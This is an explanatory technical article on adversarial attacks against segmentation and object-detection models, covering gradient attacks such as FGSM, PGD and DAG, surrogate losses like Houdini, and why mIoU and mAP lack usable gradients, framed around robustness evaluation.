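# Adversarial attacks on semantic segmentation and object detection: surrogate losses and gradient approximation

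## What do segmentation and detection models output, and what does an attack change?

A semantic segmentation model assigns a class, such as road, person or sky, to every pixel of an image. An object detector draws a rectangular box around each object it finds and labels the box with a class. Both tasks are forms of dense prediction, in which a model produces many outputs per image rather than a single label for the whole image, as an image classifier does. Driving systems, surveillance cameras and medical imaging software use these models.

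An adversarial attack on a segmentation or detection model is a small, deliberate change to the image that makes the output wrong. The change is often too faint for a person to notice. Researchers mostly use attacks to measure robustness. They call a model robust if its output survives the strongest attack they can mount, so a weak attack makes a fragile model look safe. Most attacks follow a gradient, which shows whether to raise or lower each colour value in the image to increase a chosen quantity. The benchmark scores, mIoU and mAP, have no usable gradient, so the attacker instead optimises a differentiable substitute called a surrogate loss. How well the attack works depends on how closely this loss matches the attacker's real goal.

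### From logits to a label map

Modern segmentation networks draw heavily on *Fully Convolutional Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Long, Shelhamer and Darrell, 2014), which converted networks for classifying whole images into networks that output a grid of class scores. For PASCAL VOC, a benchmark with 20 object classes plus background, the network computes 21 raw class scores, called logits, at each position of a coarse grid and then interpolates the grid up to the size of the image. The output for a 500 × 500 image is 21 logits for each of 250,000 pixels, or 5.25 million numbers.

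The softmax function turns the logits of one pixel into probabilities. If $u_k$ is the logit of class $k$, then

$$p_k = \frac{e^{u_k}}{\sum_j e^{u_j}}$$

Suppose a pixel of road has logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person. Softmax converts these to probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The model then applies an argmax, which picks the class with the highest value, and labels the pixel "road". The true-class probability $p$ is the probability of the correct label, here 0.84.

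Suppose an attack moves the logits to 3, 3.1 and 1. The true-class probability falls to 0.45, below pavement's 0.49, so the label flips to pavement. Lowering the road logit further would reduce $p$ but would not change the already wrong label, and this difference matters when an attacker chooses a loss.

### Three ways to build a detector

A detector outputs a list of detected objects. Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection*, write each entry as five values: two coordinates for a corner of the box, a height, a width and a class. Most boxes also have a confidence for each class, and many detectors compute a separate objectness score, which estimates whether the box contains any object at all. The final list is short because the detector filters a much longer list of candidates. Detectors differ in how they produce and filter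 these candidates.

One-stage detectors predict boxes and classes in a single pass. *You Only Look Once* (Redmon, Divvala and colleagues, 2015) introduced the original YOLO, which divides the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicts two boxes per cell, for a total of 98 candidates. Each box's confidence combines the probability that it holds an object with the expected overlap between the box and the true outline. YOLO multiplies this confidence by the cell's class probabilities. For example, a box with confidence 0.9 in a cell with a "dog" probability of 0.8 has a dog score of 0.72.

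A large dog may span several grid cells and get several boxes. Non-maximum suppression (NMS) removes the duplicates. For each class, it keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes every other box that overlaps it by more than a set threshold, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. In YOLO this step adds only 2–3 points of mAP, because the grid already spreads the boxes out. Redmon and colleagues describe it as more critical for the older R-CNN detector, which starts from about 2,000 overlapping regions.

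The two-stage family of detectors began with R-CNN. As *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) explains, a two-stage detector first generates proposals, regions that probably contain something, and then classifies each proposal and refines its position. The best-known example is *Faster R-CNN* (Ren, He and colleagues, 2015). Its first stage slides a small network over the image features and, at each position, scores nine reference boxes of different sizes and shapes, called anchors. A 1000 × 600 image has roughly 20,000 anchors. This objectness score only separates objects from background. NMS with an overlap threshold of 0.7 then cuts the proposals to about 2,000, and in the standard test setting at most 300 of the highest-scoring ones go on to the classifier. A region dropped here never gets a class, so an attacker who lowers its objectness far enough doesn't need to fool the classifier.

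*End-to-End Object Detection with Transformers* (Carion, Massa et al., 2020) removed both anchors and NMS. Its detector, DETR, has a fixed set of 100 object queries, learned vectors that work as slots. A transformer, a network whose attention layers combine information from the whole image and from the other slots, turns each query into one box and one softmax over the classes plus an extra "no object" class. This extra class takes the place of an objectness score. The number of queries limits how many objects the model can detect at once, as *MDETR* (2021) points out. The limit is rarely a problem on COCO, the usual detection benchmark, where an image has seven labelled objects on average and most slots should come out as "no object".

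DETR learns to avoid duplicate boxes during training. An algorithm pairs each true object with exactly one slot, and the loss pushes all unpaired slots towards "no object", so a second box on the same object counts as an error. Carion and colleagues checked this by running NMS on the output of every decoder layer. NMS improved the results after the first layer, where the slots have not yet exchanged information, but made them slightly worse after the last layers, where it deleted correct boxes. This approach made training very long. *Where, How, and When* (2026) lists Deformable DETR, DAB-DETR and DN-DETR among the successors that shorten it.

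### What the attacker may change

An adversarial perturbation $\delta$ is the set of numbers that the attacker adds to the colour values of an image $x$. The perturbation budget $\epsilon$ limits its size. Most work on segmentation measures this size with the $\ell_\infty$ norm, the largest change to any single colour value, and requires $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

Image files usually store each colour as a whole number from 0 to 255, which is why papers write budgets as fractions of 255. A budget of 8/255 lets the attacker raise or lower each colour value by up to 8, about 3% of the full range. For a pixel with red 120, green 64 and blue 250, the attacker may set red anywhere from 112 to 128, green from 56 to 72, and blue from 242 to 255, the maximum value. The same limit applies to every pixel separately, so changing one pixel by the full amount does not reduce how much the others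 can change.

For segmentation, Croce, Singh and Hein (2023), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation and Fast Training of Robust Semantic Segmentation Models*, write the attacker's problem as

$$\max_{\delta} \sum_a L\big(f(x+\delta)_a,\, y_a\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon, \quad x+\delta \in [0,1]$$

Here $a$ runs over the pixels, $f(x+\delta)_a$ holds the logits of pixel $a$, $y_a$ is its correct label, and $L$ is the surrogate loss. The last condition keeps the result a valid image, with colours scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Patch attacks don't fit this formulation because they confine the change to a small region, usually a rectangle. Some of them work as printed stickers.

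Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attacker has the whole model, including its weights, and can compute gradients through it. A black-box attacker can't see inside the model, but may be able to submit images and read the resulting boxes and scores. Alternatively, the attacker may compute the perturbation on a differentiable substitute model and hope that it also works on the target model. Nguyen and colleagues add a grey-box category for partial knowledge, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights. Robustness tests mostly assume white-box access because it gives the attacker the most information.

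An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output, while a targeted attack must produce a particular one. Croce and colleagues show an example with a budget of 2/255 and "grass" or "sky" as the target, in which the segmentation map of an ordinarily trained model changes completely while the image looks the same. Attacks on detectors can cause more kinds of error: objects can vanish, boxes can appear where there is nothing, or a correct box can get the wrong class. Nguyen and colleagues count vanishing as a targeted attack whose target is the background. They also describe attacks that aim to slow the detector down, rather than reduce its accuracy, by flooding NMS with boxes.

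### FGSM and PGD

The simplest gradient attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x, y)\big)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ has one entry for each colour value. FGSM keeps only the sign of each entry and moves every colour value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss.

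Goodfellow and colleagues use a linear model to explain why such small changes can have a large effect. If an output is a weighted sum of $n$ inputs and the weights have average magnitude $m$, the perturbation $\epsilon \operatorname{sign}(w)$ shifts that output by $\epsilon m n$. The shift grows with the number of inputs even though no single input changes by more than $\epsilon$. A 500 × 500 colour image has 750,000 inputs, so with a budget of 8/255 and weights averaging 0.001 in magnitude, the output shifts by about 23.5. In the road example above, a shift of just over 2 between two logits was enough to flip the label. Real networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argue that they are close enough for the attack to work. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, FGSM made one network misclassify 89.4% of the attacked images, using a large budget of 0.25, or about 64/255.

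A single step trusts the gradient at the starting image all the way to the edge of the budget. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$x^{(t+1)} = \Pi\Big(x^{(t)} + \alpha \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)}, y)\big)\Big)$$

The step size is $\alpha$, and $\Pi$ is the projection, which for this kind of budget is clipping. It moves any colour value more than $\epsilon$ from the original back to that limit and keeps every value within the valid range. With a step of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255, a red value of 120 could rise to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would give 130, which the projection would return to 128. The attack increases the loss, despite the word "descent" in its name.

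PGD became the standard attack largely through the work of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They ran PGD from up to 100,000 random starting points within the budget around the same image. The final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no other attack using only gradients would do much better. They also used PGD to attack images during training so that the model would learn from them, a method called adversarial training. They tested classifiers of small images (MNIST digits and CIFAR-10 photographs), so their results do not show how PGD behaves when the loss sums over a quarter of a million pixels.

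The step size is hard to choose by hand. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) introduces APGD, which automatically adapts the step size to the attack's progress and the number of iterations available. In the paper's tests, APGD reached higher losses than fixed-step PGD.

### How the benchmarks score a model

Pixel accuracy is the share of pixels that the model labels correctly. It equals $\sum_i n_{ii} / \sum_i t_i$, where $n_{ij}$ is the number of pixels of class $i$ that the model labels as class $j$, and $t_i$ is the total number of pixels of class $i$.

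Intersection over union (IoU) looks at one class at a time. It divides the pixels where prediction and truth agree on the class by all the pixels that belong to the class in either:

$$\text{IoU}_i = \frac{n_{ii}}{t_i + \sum_j n_{ji} - n_{ii}}$$

The mean of the per-class IoU scores is mIoU. Benchmarks normally add up the pixel counts over the entire test set before dividing, so mIoU is not an average of scores for single images. Pixel accuracy and mIoU can differ widely. About three-quarters of the labels in the PASCAL VOC data that Long and colleagues used are background. A model that labeled every pixel as background would score around 75% in pixel accuracy, but its mIoU over 21 classes would be under 4% because the other 20 classes would score zero.

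For detectors, IoU compares two boxes. Two 100 × 100 boxes, one shifted sideways by 50 pixels, share 5,000 pixels and together cover 15,000, so their IoU is 0.33. A predicted box counts as correct if it has the right class and its IoU with a true box reaches a threshold, commonly 0.5. A second box on an object that already has a correct one counts as wrong.

Precision is the share of predicted boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of true objects that the detector has found. To compute average precision (AP) for a class, the evaluator sorts the boxes by confidence, goes down the list, and tracks both quantities. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Take a test set with two objects and three predicted boxes:

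| Confidence | Correct? | Precision so far | Recall so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| 0.8 | no | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 0.6 | yes | 2/3 | 2/2 |

Recall rises twice, by one half each time. Precision is 1 at the first rise and 2/3 at the second, so AP = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 2/3 ≈ 0.83. The wrong box lowers AP only because it ranks above a correct one. If its confidence were 0.5, it would rank below both correct boxes and AP would be 1.

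Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of AP over classes and usually over several IoU thresholds. Nguyen and colleagues reserve "mAP" for the average over thresholds, while Carion and colleagues call that average "AP". The threshold makes a large difference to the score. The basic DETR model scores 62.4 on COCO at a threshold of 0.5, 44.2 at 0.75, and 42.0 averaged over the full range.

### Many outputs, one perturbation

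An attack on an image classifier has to flip one prediction, but according to Croce and colleagues, an attack on a segmentation model has to flip 100,000 or more per image, ideally within a few iterations. Detectors have fewer outputs, but to hide a single dog from a detector, an attack has to suppress every candidate box that could replace the best one.

All of these outputs depend on the same perturbation. *TsallisPGD* (Matyasko, Lou and colleagues, 2026) attributes the much greater difficulty of attacking segmentation than classification to the need to change all the pixel predictions simultaneously. The gradient in the PGD step is a sum over pixels, whose contributions can conflict. Raising one red value may help to change the predicted label of a patch of road while making a nearby pedestrian easier to recognise. PGD takes the sign of the sum, so that red value moves in a single direction,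 determined by the pixels with the largest gradients.

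## Why can an attacker not follow the gradient of mIoU or mAP?

PGD needs a loss that changes when the image changes slightly. mIoU and mAP mostly don't, because both come from counting right and wrong outputs, and a count stays the same until some pixel switches its label or some box switches from right to wrong.

### A score made of steps

Suppose an image has four pixels whose true labels are road, road, road and person. The model labels the third pixel "person" and gets the other three right. Road then has two correct pixels out of a union of three, for an IoU of 2/3. Person has one correct pixel out of a union of two, for an IoU of 1/2. The mIoU is the mean of the two, 0.58.

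An attacker now lowers the road logit of the second pixel, whose person logit is 1. The table also gives the pixel's cross-entropy, the usual training loss, which equals $-\log p$:

| Road logit | True-class probability | Cross-entropy | Label | mIoU of the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.88 | 0.13 | road | 0.58 |
| 2.0 | 0.73 | 0.31 | road | 0.58 |
| 1.1 | 0.52 | 0.64 | road | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.48 | 0.74 | person | 0.33 |

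Cross-entropy rises in every row, but mIoU stays constant until the label flips, then drops in one jump. The derivative of mIoU with respect to the logit is zero except when the logit is exactly 1, where the two logits tie and the derivative does not exist. By the chain rule, the gradient of mIoU with respect to the image is this zero times the gradient of the logit, so it is zero for every colour value. PGD would take the sign of zero and leave the image unchanged.

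Pixel accuracy has the same flat stretches, but it is a sum in which each pixel's contribution is independent of the others. IoU is a ratio, so the effect of flipping one pixel depends on the rest. In the example, flipping the second pixel lowered mIoU by 0.25. Had the third pixel been right, mIoU would have started at 1 and the same flip would have lowered it by 0.42. Researchers call such a score non-decomposable because it cannot be written as a sum of separate terms, one per output. *SegPAR* (2026) describes an attack that needs no gradient and uses only the predicted labels, but even its objective is the share of changed labels, not mIoU.

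Pooling the counts over the test set makes this worse, because the damage done in one image then depends on the predictions in all the others. Croce and colleagues therefore consider direct optimisation of mIoU intractable. Suppose that one test image has 100 bicycle pixels, another has 10,000, and the model labels both images correctly. An attack that makes the model miss every pixel of the small bicycle lowers the pooled IoU of the class from 1 to 0.99. If IoU were computed for each image and then averaged, it would fall to 0.5. *RankSEG-RMA* (Wang and Dai, 2025) favours the per-image version, partly because large objects dominate the pooled one.

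### Sorting, matching and deleting boxes

mAP has the same flat stretches and the same dependence on other images, and several more hard steps on top. Henderson and Ferrari (2016), in *End-to-end training of object class detectors for mean average precision*, set these out when they tried to train a detector on mAP itself.

Confidences affect AP only through their order. In the earlier three-box example, a wrong box with confidence 0.8 ranked between correct boxes at 0.9 and 0.6. Raising the wrong box's confidence to 0.89 does not change AP. Once it passes 0.9, AP falls from 0.83 to 0.58, or to 0.67 on benchmarks that first fill in the dips in the precision-recall curve. With the dips filled in, a wrong box can sometimes overtake a correct one without changing AP. The ranking includes boxes from every test image, so how much a wrong box lowers AP also depends on confidences in other images.

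Matching boxes to objects adds a threshold. If a 100 × 100 box slides sideways off an object of the same size, its IoU is 0.504 after 33 pixels and 0.493 after 34. With a threshold of 0.5, the first 33 pixels have no effect and the 34th makes the box wrong. Averaging over several thresholds produces more and smaller steps, but the metric is still flat between them.

NMS can turn a small change in confidence into a large change in the detections. Suppose box A overlaps box B, and B overlaps box C, but A and C don't overlap. With confidences of 0.90, 0.89 and 0.80, NMS keeps A and C and deletes B. If A's confidence drops by 0.02 to 0.88, B ranks first, and NMS keeps only B. The gradient just before the swap does not reflect this change.

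Henderson and Ferrari conclude that the derivatives of mAP are zero almost everywhere and undefined where mAP jumps. They trained a detector on mAP by using artificial slopes in their place, and it performed about as well as a conventionally trained one. Attackers mostly avoid the problem by attacking the candidate boxes before NMS.

The share of correctly classified candidates is easier to approximate, but it can be badly misleading. If 20 of Faster R-CNN's roughly 20,000 anchors lie on objects, a detector that labels every anchor as background classifies 99.9% of them correctly but finds no objects. In *AP-Loss for Accurate One-Stage Object Detection*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2020) use this imbalance to argue for training one-stage detectors on AP. The imbalance also matters to attackers, because the few anchors that decide the result make up a tiny part of an average over all anchors.

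### What a surrogate loss should guarantee

A surrogate loss must have a gradient, and following that gradient must also change mIoU or mAP. The average brightness of an image has a gradient, for example, but following it would only make the image brighter.

In the theory of training, this requirement is known as consistency. Osokin, Bach and Lacoste-Julien (2017), in *On Structured Prediction Theory with Calibrated Convex Surrogate Losses*, ask whether minimising the surrogate with infinite data also minimises the task loss, the error measure that people actually care about. For classification, the task loss is the zero-one error, which is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. Let $R_L(h)$ be the expected surrogate loss of a model $h$, $R_{01}(h)$ its expected zero-one error, and let a star mark the lowest attainable value. A surrogate is consistent if, for any sequence of models $h_n$,

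$$R_L(h_n) - R_L^* \to 0 \quad \Longrightarrow \quad R_{01}(h_n) - R_{01}^* \to 0$$

Cross-entropy has this property. *Cross-Entropy Loss Functions* (2023) proves a stronger result, which bounds the gap between a model's zero-one error and the lowest in its family in terms of the corresponding gap in cross-entropy. Cross-entropy tracks classification accuracy in this sense. The guarantee also covers pixel accuracy, which depends only on the sum of the zero-one errors over pixels.

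Eelbode, Bertels and colleagues (2020), in *Optimization for Medical Image Segmentation*, prove that no weighting of cross-entropy makes it a good approximation of the Dice score. Dice is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two areas, and it always ranks two predictions for the same class in the same order as IoU. Their proof relies on small objects. If an object occupies 100 pixels in an image of a million, and a prediction covers the object plus 10,000 pixels of background, pixel accuracy is 99%, and it stays at about 99% however one weights missed pixels and false positives. The IoU is 0.01. On six medical segmentation tasks, Eelbode and colleagues also found that networks trained with cross-entropy scored worse on Dice and IoU than networks trained with losses modelled on those scores.

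Even when a model's probabilities are exactly right, thresholding them may not give the best Dice or IoU. In *RankSEG*, Dai and Li (2022) prove that training with cross-entropy and then applying a fixed threshold can miss the best possible Dice score. A two-pixel example, adapted from one that Wang and Dai give for Dice, shows that the same is true of IoU. Suppose that one pixel belongs to an object with probability 0.7 and another, independently, with probability 0.45. The usual threshold of 0.5 marks only the first pixel, for an expected IoU of 0.543, while marking both would give 0.575. Because the threshold causes this shortfall, Dai and Li keep the cross-entropy training and change how the model turns probabilities into labels.

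An obvious alternative is to make IoU itself differentiable. The soft Jaccard loss ("Jaccard index" is another name for IoU) replaces the hard predictions for a class with its probabilities $q_a$:

$$L = 1 - \frac{\sum_a y_a q_a}{\sum_a y_a + \sum_a q_a - \sum_a y_a q_a}$$

Here $y_a$ is 1 if pixel $a$ belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. According to Wang and Dai, it is not known whether this loss is consistent, and a well-known alternative, the Lovász hinge, is inconsistent. However, Osokin and colleagues show that an inconsistent surrogate may reach a tolerable error much faster than a consistent one, so an inconsistent loss may still be worth using.

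All of this theory concerns training, which makes a loss small. An attacker makes the loss large, and so needs one that bounds the error from below instead of from above. Cross-entropy with a base-2 logarithm is never below the zero-one error, because a wrongly labelled pixel has a true-class probability of at most 1/2 and therefore a loss of at least 1. Someone who trains the average loss down to 0.05 knows that at most 5% of the pixels are wrong. But an attacker who raises it to 0.97 may not have caused any errors, because with two classes every pixel could have a true-class probability of 0.51 and still be labelled correctly.

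*Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) argues that when an attack on an image classifier maximises an upper bound on the error, it isn't guaranteed to cause an error. For a single output, a large enough loss does guarantee one. With 21 classes, a true-class probability below 1/21 can't be the highest, so the label must be wrong. But a large loss summed over 250,000 pixels doesn't guarantee that each pixel is wrong, because a few pixels with very large losses can account for most of the sum. The attacker would rather have a lower bound on the error.

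### Houdini: the task loss times a probability

Cisse, Neverova and colleagues (2017), in *Houdini*, designed a surrogate of this kind for any model that picks the highest-scoring output. For segmentation, an output is a whole label map. Let $y$ be the correct map, $\hat y$ the predicted map and $g(\cdot)$ the model's score for a map. The task loss $\ell(\hat y, y)$ can be one minus the mIoU of the image. With the margin $d = g(y) - g(\hat y)$, the Houdini loss is

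$$\ell_H = P_{\gamma \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)}\big[d < \gamma\big] \cdot \ell(\hat y, y)$$

The first factor is the probability that a standard normal random number $\gamma$ exceeds the margin $d$. Since the predicted map has the highest score, $d$ is zero or negative, and the probability is between one half and 1. Houdini therefore lies between half the task loss and the full task loss.

The probability is the area under the normal curve to the right of $d$, so its derivative with respect to $d$ is $-\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}} e^{-d^2/2}$. The task loss is piecewise constant and acts as a fixed multiplier. This gives

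$$\frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g(y)} = -\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-d^2/2}\, \ell(\hat y, y), \qquad \frac{\partial \ell_H}{\partial g(\hat y)} = +\frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-d^2/2}\, \ell(\hat y, y)$$

and zero for every other map. Backpropagation carries these values back to the image. Each step lowers the score of the correct map and raises that of the predicted one.

The factor $e^{-d^2/2}$ is 1 at a margin of 0, 0.61 at ±1 and 0.01 at ±3. Cisse and colleagues expect small margins in a trained network, so they treat the factor as roughly 1, which is optimistic for a model that is confident in its labels. But the factor may matter less than it seems to, because for a single image both it and the task loss multiply the entire gradient. FGSM and PGD keep only the gradient's signs, which a positive multiplier can't change, so mIoU influences the direction of a step only through the choice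 of $\hat y$.

That choice is awkward in an untargeted attack. If the prediction is perfect, $\hat y$ equals $y$, the task loss and the gradient are both zero, and the attack can't start. Real predictions contain some mistakes, but these don't help much. Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* that the score of a map is the product of its pixels' class probabilities. At 0.99 per pixel, the product over 250,000 pixels is about $10^{-1091}$, which a computer rounds to zero, so a working version has to rescale it, for instance by taking logarithms. The score is then a sum over pixels, and the terms cancel wherever $\hat y$ and $y$ agree, so only pixels that are already wrong would contribute to the gradient.

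Cisse and colleagues therefore let the untargeted attacker replace $\hat y$ with another map, such as the one with the second-highest score. This lets the attack start but weakens the guarantee, because Houdini is now a lower bound on the damage that the chosen map would do, and the model doesn't output that map until the attack succeeds. In a targeted attack, the attacker replaces $y$ with the desired map and minimises the loss.

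To test the method on segmentation, they attacked a network called Dilation10 on the validation images of Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. They compared Houdini with the network's training loss by the size of the perturbation, which they call perceptibility and measure as the root mean square change to the image:

| Attack | Stopping point | Training loss | Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted | mIoU halved | 0.0037 | 0.0026 |
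| Untargeted | convergence or 300 iterations | 0.0117 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted | mIoU halved | 0.0074 | 0.0054 |
| Targeted | convergence or 300 iterations | 0.0389 | 0.0392 |

Houdini halved the mIoU with a perturbation about 30% smaller. The advantage disappeared for targeted attacks run to convergence, although the paper's abstract describes the perturbations as less perceptible in all cases. Most later robustness tests instead fix a limit on the change to each colour value, such as 8/255, and compare the damage. A smaller root mean square change at equal damage doesn't show how far mIoU would fall under such a limit.

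The gain was clearer in human pose estimation, where a model locates a person's joints. Attacks using the Houdini loss reduced the share of correctly placed joints to zero in about 100 iterations, while attacks using the training loss had not reached zero after 300.

### An upper bound that splits by image

Houdini can take the mIoU of one image as its task loss, but the benchmark pools all the images. Croce and colleagues get round the pooling with an inequality. For class $s$, let $TP_s$ be the correctly labelled pixels (true positives), $FN_s$ the pixels of the class that the model misses (false negatives) and $FP_s$ the pixels that it wrongly assigns to the class (false positives), all counted over the test set. The class has $N_s = TP_s + FN_s$ pixels in total, and the union in its IoU is $N_s + FP_s$. Dropping the false positives makes the denominator smaller, so

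$$\text{IoU}_s = \frac{TP_s}{N_s + FP_s} \le \frac{TP_s}{N_s} = \text{Acc}_s$$

The right-hand side is the accuracy on class $s$. Averaging over the $K$ classes, and writing $TP_{si}$ for the true positives of class $s$ in image $i$, gives

$$\text{mIoU} \le \frac{1}{K}\sum_s \text{Acc}_s = \sum_i \left( \frac{1}{K} \sum_s \frac{TP_{si}}{N_s} \right)$$

mIoU is thus at most the class-balanced accuracy, in which every class has equal weight. The bound splits into one term per image because $N_s$ depends only on the true labels, which the attacker can't change. Every correct pixel of class $s$ adds $1/(K N_s)$, whatever the model predicts elsewhere. If a test set has 500 traffic-light pixels and 100,000 road pixels, flipping one traffic-light pixel lowers the bound 200 times as much as flipping one road pixel.

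An upper bound on mIoU suits an attacker who wants to lower mIoU, because if the attack brings the bound to zero, mIoU must be zero as well. Croce and colleagues take the class sizes from the training set to avoid using information from the test set, so in practice they attack an estimate of the bound. The number of true positives is still a count with a zero gradient, so they replace it with a differentiable loss, a class-weighted cross-entropy over the pixels that are still classified correctly.

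The bound can be far from the score. With 80 true positives, 20 false negatives and 60 false positives, the IoU is 80/160 = 0.5, but the class accuracy is 80/100 = 0.8. In general,

$$\text{Acc}_s = \text{IoU}_s \left(1 + \frac{FP_s}{N_s}\right)$$

so the two agree when there are no false positives and drift apart as false positives grow relative to the size of the class. The gap is widest for a small class whose label spreads over other things. The 100-pixel object with 10,000 false positives has an IoU of 0.01 and a class accuracy of 1.

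An attack on the bound also ignores which wrong label a pixel receives. Suppose the model labels every pixel correctly, the test set has 100,000 sky pixels along with its 500 traffic-light pixels, and an attack mislabels 1,000 road pixels. The bound falls by the same amount whether they become sky or traffic light, but mislabeling them as sky lowers the sky IoU only to 0.99, while mislabeling them as traffic light lowers the traffic-light IoU to 0.33.

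## How did the first attacks handle thousands of pixels and boxes at once?

The first attacks built for dense prediction appeared in March and April 2017. They treated an image as a large set of separate classification problems, added up one loss per pixel or box, and followed the gradient of the sum rather than trying to optimise mIoU or mAP.

### Hiding every pedestrian

Fischer, Kumar and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Image Segmentation*, changed existing classification attacks very little. They kept cross-entropy and signed, clipped steps like those of PGD, but replaced the single target label with a map that gives every pixel a target label. To hide pedestrians, they started from the model's prediction and gave each "person" pixel the label of the nearest pixel of another class, so a person in front of a building was labelled as building. All other pixels kept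 their predicted labels. The attack then lowered the cross-entropy between the model's output and this map, changing each colour value by at most one level out of 255 per step.

On Cityscapes, with a perturbation budget of about 10/255, the attack hid over 85% of the person pixels and preserved over 97% of the background. It started close to its goal, because the predictions outside the pedestrians already matched the target map. Making every object in the image wrong requires changing many more predictions.

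### Dense Adversary Generation

In *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017) used one algorithm, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), to handle thousands of pixels or boxes at once. DAG starts from a list of everything the model classifies separately, which means pixels for a segmentation model and proposals for a two-stage detector.

DAG first gives every item on the list a wrong label. It draws one random reshuffling of the classes per image, so in a given image all dog pixels might get the label "train" and all cat pixels "sofa". If $u_{n,k}$ is the logit of class $k$ for item $n$, $y_n$ the correct label and $y'_n$ the assigned wrong one, the surrogate loss is

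$$L = \sum_n \big( u_{n,y_n} - u_{n,y'_n} \big)$$

The attack makes this sum small, which pushes the correct logit down and the wrong one up. For example, a road pixel whose wrong label is "person", with logits of 4 for road, 2 for pavement and 1 for person, contributes 4 − 1 = 3 to the sum.

At each iteration $m$, DAG checks which items the model still classifies correctly. Xie and colleagues call these the active set, $T_m$, and only they contribute to the gradient:

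$$r_m = \sum_{n \in T_m} \nabla_x \big( u_{n,y'_n} - u_{n,y_n} \big)$$

An item leaves the set as soon as the model gives it any wrong label. If the road pixel's logits move to 2.4, 2.5 and 1.9, the model classifies it as pavement and DAG stops attacking it, although the assigned label was "person". The assigned label only sets the direction of the attack. If an item's label flips back to the correct one, the item rejoins the set at the next iteration.

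DAG then rescales the gradient and adds it to the image:

$$r'_m = \frac{\gamma}{\|r_m\|_\infty}\, r_m, \qquad \gamma = 0.5$$

The colour value with the largest gradient changes by 0.5 on the 0–255 scale, and the others change in proportion to their gradients. If the largest gradient is 20 and another is 4, the two values change by 0.5 and 0.1, whereas PGD would change both by the same amount. The loop ends when the active set is empty, or after 200 iterations for segmentation and 150 for detection. On PASCAL VOC, the attack needed 32 to 54 iterations on average, depending on the network, and fewer than 1% of images reached the iteration limit.

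The active set is harder to empty on larger images. Rony, Pesquet and Ben Ayed (2022) point out in *Proximal Splitting Adversarial Attack for Semantic Segmentation* that on Cityscapes some pixels usually stay correct even after hundreds of iterations, and that the released DAG code stops once 99% of the pixels are wrong.

Unlike PGD, DAG has no projection step, so only the number of iterations limits the total change. In theory, 200 steps of 0.5 could move a colour value by 100 levels. The typical change was far smaller. Xie and colleagues report a root mean square of at most 0.003 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than one level. But the size varied widely between images. In one example from *Transferable Adversarial Attacks for Image and Video Object Detection* (2018), DAG fooled a detector on a picture of a cat in a single iteration, but needed 81 iterations for a picture of a motorbike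 and left very obvious noise on it.

Rony and colleagues measured how much of this change was unnecessary. They ran DAG on four newer segmentation models and recorded the largest change to any colour value once 99% of the pixels were misclassified. The median was between 5/255 and 9/255. Their own attack, which searches for the smallest perturbation that achieves the same result, needed only 0.24/255 to 0.51/255, so DAG can show that a model is vulnerable but greatly overestimates the perturbation needed to fool it.

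### Proposals that move

Faster R-CNN generates its proposals from the image, so perturbing the image also changes the list of proposals to attack. Xie and colleagues found that an attack could make the detector misclassify every original proposal and still fail, because the detector classified the new ones correctly.

They attacked so many proposals that any new one would lie close to one already attacked. To do this, they raised the threshold of the NMS step in the proposal network from 0.70 to 0.90, which increased the average number of proposals per image from about 300 to about 3,000. For example, in a row of 100 × 100 boxes, each shifted sideways from the last, NMS keeps two boxes at a threshold of 0.70 only if they are at least 18 pixels apart, while at 0.90, 6 pixels are enough. A new proposal that falls between two of the boxes kept at 0.90 is then at most a few pixels from one that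 the detector already misclassifies, so the detector will probably misclassify the new one too.

DAG attacks only those proposals whose IoU with a true object and confidence for that object's class both exceed 0.1. Xie and colleagues tested the reasoning by varying the NMS threshold between 0.6 and 0.9. As the threshold rose, the set of proposals became denser, the attacked detector's mAP fell, and the attack took more iterations.

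They argue that detectors are harder to attack than segmentation models because an image has far more possible boxes than pixels. Their iteration counts give this only mixed support. When both models used the same VGG network, the attack took an average of 41 iterations on the detector, fewer than the 54 it took on the segmentation model.

The method requires proposals to attack, so it can't be applied directly to one-stage detectors such as YOLO, as Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020) note in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*.

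### The damage, and the shuffled-noise control

Xie and colleagues tested DAG on fully convolutional networks (FCN) for segmentation and on Faster R-CNN for detection. Each model contains a backbone, a network originally designed to classify whole images, which computes the features that the rest of the model uses. The backbones here were AlexNet, ZFNet and VGG. Scores are mIoU for segmentation and mAP for detection, in percent:

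| Model | Clean | DAG | Shuffled DAG noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| FCN, AlexNet | 48.04 | 3.98 | 48.04 |
| FCN, VGG | 65.49 | 4.09 | 65.47 |
| Faster R-CNN, ZFNet, trained on VOC 2007 | 58.70 | 3.61 | 58.33 |
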